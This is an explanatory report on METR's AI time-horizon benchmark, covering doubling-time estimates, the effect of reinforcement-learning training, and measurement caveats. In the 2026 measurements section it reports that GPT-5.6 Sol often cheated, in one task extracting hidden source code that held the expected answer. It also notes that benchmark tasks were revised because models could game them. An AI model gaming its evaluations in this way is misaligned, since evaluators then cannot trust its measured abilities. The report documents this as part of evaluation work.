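# Is AI progress on task-length benchmarks slowing in exponential terms as training shifts to reinforcement learning?

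## What is a time horizon, and what would slowing mean?

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) puts the horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over those six years the horizon grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year.

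Growth then sped up while AI companies were changing how they train their models. Researchers disagree about whether the faster pace can last.

### How METR builds the measure

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and seven are research engineering problems of eight hours each. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Converting data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes about 56 minutes. An eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs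 30 times faster.

METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that suits quantities differing by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

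Each model attempts the same tasks, about eight times each. It works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results. An automatic grader scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. Related tasks count for less, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures:

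logit p = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and the logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The fitting procedure chooses h and b to make the observed results as likely as possible. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, which means even odds, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of task length lowers the logit by b, so success falls off faster when b is larger. For example, a model with h = 16 hours and b = 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 65% on eight-hour tasks, 35% on 32-hour tasks and 23% on 64-hour tasks.

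The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 80% horizon therefore lies 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon:

h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/b)

For the model in the example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon of 16 hours, or about a fifth of it, which is 3.2 hours. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling, writes the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/b), with b rescaled for natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and grew at almost the same rate as them.

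Two numbers fix the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Getting better at very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and lower its 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limitations.

METR has changed its task suite twice since the first version, TH1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 are eight hours or longer, up from 14 in TH1, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. TH2 followed in November 2026, alongside *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). TH2 has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

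### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 16-hour time horizon are the time people would need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty, not the time a model spends working on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is partly an average over tasks that suit the model and tasks that do not. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to whether it suits a model. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that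 some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for models, while other jobs would take people extremely long but models very little time.

A task's length also has to come from work whose parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one. METR gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, because each fix exposes problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand.

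A time horizon doesn't apply to all jobs, either. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, much like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project can be far quicker. On real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Horizons differ greatly between fields too. METR reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

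Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. The growth rate is more certain, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human times in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The scale itself is less settled. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any harder for models as their length increases from two to 30 minutes.

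### Doubling times and slowing

The doubling time, T, is the time that the frontier horizon, meaning the horizon of the best models, takes to double. If the frontier horizon is h₀ today and T is constant, then after m months it is

h(m) = h₀ × 2^(m/T)

A shorter doubling time means faster growth. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months falls between the TH1.1 estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. The table shows growth at the seven-month and 3.6-month doubling times, starting from 16 hours, the length above which METR considers TH1.1 measurements unreliable.

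| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold | 161 hours | 1,625 hours |

Suppose the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to seven. The growth rate falls from about 900% a year to about 230%, which is a large slowdown in exponential terms. Yet the horizon rises by 36 hours in the first year, more than twice the total gain of all earlier years. With any constant doubling time under 12 months, the horizon more than doubles every year, so each year adds more hours than all earlier years combined. On a chart with an ordinary vertical axis, the curve would keep getting steeper and the slowdown would be hard to see. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the line would become less steep.

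A slowdown can also be gradual. If the frontier time horizon grew by a steady 145 hours every year from the same starting point, it would increase tenfold in the first year, 1.9-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Its doubling time would keep lengthening despite the constant yearly gain.

These differences affect forecasts. Kwa and colleagues chose a month of human working time (167 hours) as a milestone, partly because new employees start to produce value at around that point. A frontier time horizon of 16 hours would reach 167 hours in about 12 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in just under 24 months if it doubled every seven. The gap would be wider for a horizon of a working year.

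### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Until 2024, companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers track its progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The model can learn something from every token, and the text covers nearly every subject people write about. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

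Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a pretrained model. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. An RL environment consists of the task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader. The feedback is sparse because a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before the grader returns a single pass or fail.

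RL training involves a great many attempts, so it works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. For example, a computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a maths answer matches the known solution. RL is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to show, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. The tasks in TH1 and TH1.1 are verifiable, so companies can train on tasks much like those METR uses to test their models, even if they never train on METR's own.

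Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it runs, rather than during training. A model can use more of it by reasoning longer before it answers, or by trying an approach, checking the result and trying again. The amount can be large; according to Ord, METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each HCAST task.

The first reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, combined these methods. OpenAI used RL to train o1 to solve problems in a long chain of written steps, so that extra inference compute improved its answers. Pretraining continued, but it no longer accounted for most of the visible progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that o3 was much more capable than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, although their pretraining losses were about the same, and attributes much of the gain to RL.

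### The claim in dispute

The disputed claim is that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 is temporary, and that doubling times will lengthen as progress comes to depend on RL.

One reason progress might slow is cost. When RL took up a small part of the training budget, a company could increase it tenfold without spending much more overall. Once RL takes up a large part, another tenfold increase requires a total budget several times larger. Longer tasks also make each pass or fail result more expensive, because the model has to produce more tokens per attempt.

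Another is dependence on in-domain training data, meaning training tasks or examples of the same kind as those in the test. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has since come to expect faster progress, took this view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He pointed to an industry of companies building RL environments for particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If every new kind of task needs its own environments, the work of building them limits how fast horizons can grow.

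The remaining reason is weak generalisation. Ord hypothesises that RL makes a model much better at the tasks it is trained on, but that less of that gain carries over to other subjects than with pretraining. He cites the game-playing systems of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where RL training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another.

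## What have the measurements shown so far?

Doubling times have shortened in the measurements published up to December 2026, though each of these arguments implies that they will lengthen at some point. METR's estimate fell from about seven months in March 2025 to under four now, but part of the change comes from new tasks and from fitting the trend to more recent models.

### The first estimate

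When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. They estimated a doubling time of seven months, which METR later put at 196 days (95% confidence interval: 162 to 223 days). Kwa and colleagues also reported that growth from 2023 to 2025 alone was within 11% of the long-run rate, so a single exponential seemed to describe the whole period.

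METR also found weak evidence that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete had sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about METR's later results, notes that only six data points supported this finding.

METR compared the exponential with a straight line, which adds the same number of hours every year, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much worse. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve also looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. METR's trend line therefore can't predict a slowdown, and would show one only after new models had fallen below it.

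### The change to TH1.1

By the end of 2025, TH1 had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate. TH1.1, which METR released in January 2026, reduced that to 2.3 times. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy for a model to game. It then remeasured 14 of the 33 earlier models.

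The table shows the doubling times that METR published for each suite, with 95% confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show faster growth in later periods, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the new tasks. But the new tasks do make it look larger, because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. On TH1, for example, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, to 138 minutes for GPT-5, in August 2025, which implies a doubling every 6.2 months. On TH1.1, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 214, which implies a doubling every 4.9 months.

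METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect on the result. When it ran o3 on the new tasks with the old and the new software, it got horizons of 116 and 119 minutes.

The estimate for the whole period stayed at 196 days because METR had no TH1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined their TH1 horizons with the new ones. The points lay slightly further from a straight line than before, as one would expect if growth was slower before 2023 and faster afterwards.

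METR interprets the change cautiously. It thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, and so reflect a slightly different trend. The new doubling-time estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 is also just inside the old interval for that period. However, the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 ends at 161 days, while the TH1 interval for the whole period begins at 162. Growth has therefore very probably sped up, but the size of the speed-up depends on the choice of tasks.

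These are METR's horizons for the models that matter most to the trend, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
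| Grok 4 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's published time horizon for a model can change as METR revises its tasks and methods. For o3, it has reported 92, 94, 110 and 121 minutes. Comparing an early figure for one model with a later figure for another can therefore make progress appear to speed up or slow down when it didn't.

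### The measurements of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR published a time horizon for it on 20 February, then on 3 March corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that stops the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

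Taken at face value, the increase from just over five hours to 12 implies a doubling time of about two months. But the two models' intervals overlap widely, and both results are too imprecise to give a reliable growth rate.

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Continuing the old trend of slightly less than two doublings a year would have given somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for faster progress and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By 5 March Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, though it might not be possible to measure it.

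Extrapolating from the 12-hour horizon in February supports the change of mind. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 32 hours after ten more months, above the January median. With TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days, it would reach about 60 hours, well above Cotra's original 80th percentile.

Cotra also relied on evidence beyond the 12-hour figure. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, though these were unusually well specified.

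The same success made TH1.1 less useful. To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This limits what anyone can infer about growth after February, because a model with a 20-hour horizon could look much the same on TH1.1 as one with a 60-hour horizon.

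In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

TH2 extends the measurable range with longer tasks. Across TH1.1 and TH2 tasks, Kinniment and colleagues report that the task length AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. METR found weaker performance on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America, but progress on some capabilities is still exponential.

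A doubling time of 110 days is well below the original estimate of 196 days and lies within the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023. It is longer than the 89 days METR found on TH1.1 for models since 2024, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because the two estimates come from different sets of tasks and METR gave no interval for the 89 days. Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 alone changed the estimate for models since 2024 by 20 days.

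### Slow stretches in 2025

Growth has been uneven from model to model, and some stretches look slow. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, 217 days later. On TH1 the horizon rose from 94 to 173 minutes, or 0.88 of a doubling:

217 days ÷ log₂(173/94) ≈ 247 days

That is a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the original trend. AI companies were rapidly expanding RL during this period, so on its own this result would support the view that the fast growth of late 2024 was temporary.

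Five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a TH1 horizon of 289 minutes. Measuring from o3 to Opus 4.5 instead gives a shorter doubling time, four and a half months. The table shows the same calculation for shorter periods, using METR's estimates and the models' release dates.

| Stretch | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 6.7 months | 4.5 months |
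| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4 months | 6.2 months |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |

The slow stretch came before GPT-5 on TH1 but after it on TH1.1. The two suites share most of their tasks, so a real change of pace should appear at the same time on both. More likely, the change of tasks affected GPT-5's score more than the scores of the models just before and after it.

Over the whole period from o3 to Opus 4.5, time horizons still grew more slowly than METR's trend for models since 2024, on both suites. Extending the period to Opus 4.6 shortens the doubling time on TH1.1 to 3.8 months. Pauses of several months followed by a jump are normal when a handful of companies each release a few major models a year.

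In the summer of 2025, commentators had data only from the slower period. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, compared with one hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4 and one hour and 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader called this strong evidence against the growth curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress becomes faster than exponential. The curve predicted about four hours by the end of 2025, and the reader did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon about twice as long as GPT-5's on TH1.

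Others had expected the growth of RL to produce a large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that eight-hour horizons were plausible by August 2025. The post puts the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concludes that progress was faster than before but not by much. Eight-hour horizons arrived about six months after August 2025.

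There are fewer measurements for the period after Opus 4.6. A trend fitted to many models changes slowly as new ones are added, so the average doubling time could stay at 3.6 months even if progress has sped up or slowed over the last few months.

### Other measures of progress

The METR trend comes from one organisation and is based mostly on software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated time horizons on other benchmarks. For science questions, competition maths and competitive programming, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by sight were far shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

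These results make it unlikely that the trend on METR's own tasks was a fluke. But they date from when reasoning models were less than a year old, and task length grew fastest in fields where a computer can check the answers.

The research group Epoch AI made a more direct test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures from 2023 onwards:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score
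- the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizon
- an index of several maths benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can always fit past results closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the models released up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It also tried four ways of choosing the data, one of which filled in the days between releases, since more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

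Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's horizon and the maths index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described all three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Because METR's horizon was fitted on a log scale, this means its doubling time was between a half and a third as long for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test is much better evidence for a speed-up than for any particular growth rate.

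Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted the results best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. If so, the result fits the view that fast progress depends on training for the kind of task being tested. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

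*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a 2026 post by the benchmark's creator, converts WeirdML results into time horizons. Because the creator could not afford to time people on the 17 tasks, four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores on every task. The resulting horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8).

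The estimates of human hours are doubtful, because the creator's separate estimates for three tasks were three to eight times lower than the language models' estimates. Adjusting for this shrinks the horizons by about the same factor but only raises the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8). If every human time were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, because every horizon would be multiplied by the same number.

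WeirdML's creator saw no bend in the trend around 2024, in line with Epoch AI's result, but put little weight on this because few of the models were released before then. Growth was uneven from model to model. The horizon more than tripled in the three months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, from 1.9 to 6.2 hours. It rose by about a third in the next seven months, and then by a factor of 4.5 in the ten months to Opus 4.6. This pattern could reflect a jump with the first reasoning model followed by growth at roughly the earlier pace, or it could be random variation, since the confidence intervals are wide.

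### How index points relate to doublings

The ECI rises by points while the time horizon grows by multiples, so a straight line on one chart can match an exponential on the other. The two scales have a similar structure. In Epoch AI's maths index, which it put on a scale comparable with the ECI's, the chance that a model answers a question correctly follows

logit p = a (θ − d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a sets how sharply success changes with ability. METR's formula has the same form, with log₂ h in place of ability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. A model's ability in this sense corresponds to the logarithm of its time horizon.

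Suppose each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of k points on the index. If models gain r points a year, the horizon doubles r/k times a year, and the doubling time in months is

T = 12k/r

If each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a fixed number of points on Epoch AI's scale, steady point gains mean a constant doubling time, and a slowdown in exponential terms would appear as fewer points per year. Two models give a rough estimate of that number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and their time horizons on WeirdML were 1.9 and 14.5 hours. That is 2.9 doublings over 20 points, or about seven points per doubling. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling time of six months, and 28 points a year would mean three months.

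The conversion only works if k stays the same as models improve, and nobody has shown that it does. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same difference in temperature. Seven ECI points may correspond to one doubling of the time horizon among weak models and two among strong ones. Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore better evidence of a change's direction than of its size.

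The same caution applies to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to three times. If that meant twice as many ECI points a year and k had not changed, doubling times would have halved.

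### When the faster pace began

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. METR's estimates of the fastest growth cover all models since the start of that year, but METR chose that starting date, so it doesn't show when growth changed. A fit that begins in January 2024 will be steep even if most of the gain came in the autumn.

The horizons of individual models suggest that growth sped up in the second half of 2024 or later. On the TH1.1 tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, not clearly longer than the 3.5 minutes of GPT-4, released the year before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers, reached about an hour in February 2025. The horizon therefore rose more than tenfold in about nine months, and o1-preview was released in the middle of that period. GPT-4o may not have been the best model of its time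 on these tasks, so some of the rise could have come before reasoning models.

Part of it may also come from measuring progress by task length, because the time horizons of 2024 models were rising through the range of two to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder.

In Epoch AI's best-fitting model, progress speeds up when reasoning models arrive, and the doubling times in ryan_greenblatt's post also shorten between 2024 and 2025. The timing can't show whether RL, inference compute or written reasoning was responsible, because all three expanded within the same few months.

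## Could the benchmark hide or invent a change of pace?

Doublings of the time horizon measure progress consistently only if each one takes about the same gain in ability. Where longer tasks are hardly any harder, a small improvement in ability lengthens the horizon a lot and growth appears to speed up, while the same improvement lengthens it less where difficulty rises steeply with task length. Errors in the task lengths can have similar effects, and a shortage of long tasks can hide a change of pace.

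### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and results from 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which could rise at different rates but never fall:

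logit p = a − b f(log₂ t)

Here a is a model's ability, f converts human time into difficulty, and b sets how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. All 26 models share f and b. A fuller version of the formula lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The fitted curve is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

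A flexible curve such as a spline can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the spline predicted better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same success rates.

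The logit is zero at the 50% horizon, so f(log₂ h) = a/b. If f rises a quarter as fast as usual over some range, a given gain in ability produces four times as many doublings of the horizon there. Steady progress would seem to speed up as models entered that range and slow down as they left it. This could in principle explain the acceleration of 2024, since the frontier horizon passed 30 minutes between May 2024 and February 2025.

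The dates fit this explanation poorly. GPT-4 was already inside the flat stretch in March 2023, yet the horizon barely rose in the 14 months to GPT-4o. Growth also stayed fast after models left the stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to 12 hours, doubling every 3.2 months.

METR's published horizons also seem largely free of the distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each leading model's fitted ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the points, they fell almost exactly on METR's chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR fits its straight line to a model's results on tasks of every length, so one flat stretch barely affects the line. A doubling on METR's chart therefore represents roughly the same gain in fitted ability below 30 minutes as above it. Later doublings would require larger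 gains in ability only if the chart were redrawn with the spline.

The flat stretch is thus unlikely to have created the 2024 speed-up, though it does cast doubt on the horizon lengths in minutes for that period. Some of the spline's estimates for those models lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up. Its slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, according to a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts.

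### Errors in the human times

If the human times are all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Errors in those times affect it only if the factor is larger or smaller for longer tasks.

METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 dropped that assumption. It allowed for tasks with only a few timed attempts, attempts that failed, and tasks that nobody completed, whose lengths are estimates. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

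Doubling times changed much less, and no variation moved them by as much as 10%. Even a 10% change would only move a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 3.2 or 4.0 months, still much shorter than the earlier trend's seven months.

METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not test. If so, the hard tasks would take longer than their measured times for the people who did the easy ones. Suppose the people timed on eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on eight-minute tasks. The measured times differ by a factor of 60, or 5.9 doublings, but for people of equal skill they would differ by a factor of 120, or 6.9 doublings. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.1 months, so growth would look slower than it was. If the bias affected only the very longest tasks, it could also make a steady trend appear to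 bend downwards.

### Too few long tasks

Estimates for the best models depend on the longest tasks, which are the least well measured. The human times for 29% of TH1.1's tasks, including most of the longest, are expert estimates rather than results of timed attempts. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

METR's March note on modelling compared estimated task lengths with measured times where both existed. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of three. With errors this large, some tasks rank among the longest because someone overestimated them. The lengths listed for the longest tasks will therefore be too high on average, and so will the horizons of the few models that can do them.

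To estimate the size of the effect, METR's statistician added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but the true reduction could be anything from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

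An error that inflates only the newest horizons can make progress appear to accelerate. Applying the correction to Opus 4.6 alone lengthens the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 3.2 to 3.9 months. That would remove a good part of the apparent speedup in early 2026, but growth would still be far faster than the seven-month trend.

The shape of the fitted curve also affects the measured horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, though METR's formula gives so strong a model almost no chance of failing them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR wrote in January that a spline would be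 better than its two-parameter formula, but it had wanted a method that people could easily understand.

A few tasks can affect the estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from five research engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at problems like these, where the aim is to optimise some quantity.

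Repeating attempts at the same task doesn't help much. If attempts were independent and succeeded with the probability METR's formula gives, a model would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens 83% of the time. Eight attempts at one task therefore give far less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

These problems get worse as models approach the suite's ceiling. Suppose the suite had 31 tasks of 16 hours each, and success fell with length at the rate used in the earlier example (b = 0.6). The table shows how many of these tasks a model would pass on average.

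| Time horizon | Tasks passed, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 15.5 |
| 32 hours | 20.0 |
| 64 hours | 23.8 |
| 128 hours | 26.6 |
| 256 hours | 28.4 |

The first doubling adds 4.5 passes and the last adds 1.8, while chance typically moves the total by about two. Near the ceiling, two models can easily get the same score even if one has twice the other's horizon. A few faulty tasks that no model can pass would then make progress seem to stop.

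TH2 raises the ceiling. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. It also describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, so the problem with estimated lengths probably remains. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their report that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat or unusually steep stretch in difficulty beyond 30 hours, which a straight-line fit would not reveal.

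### A different definition gives a different pace

METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. On METR's data, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

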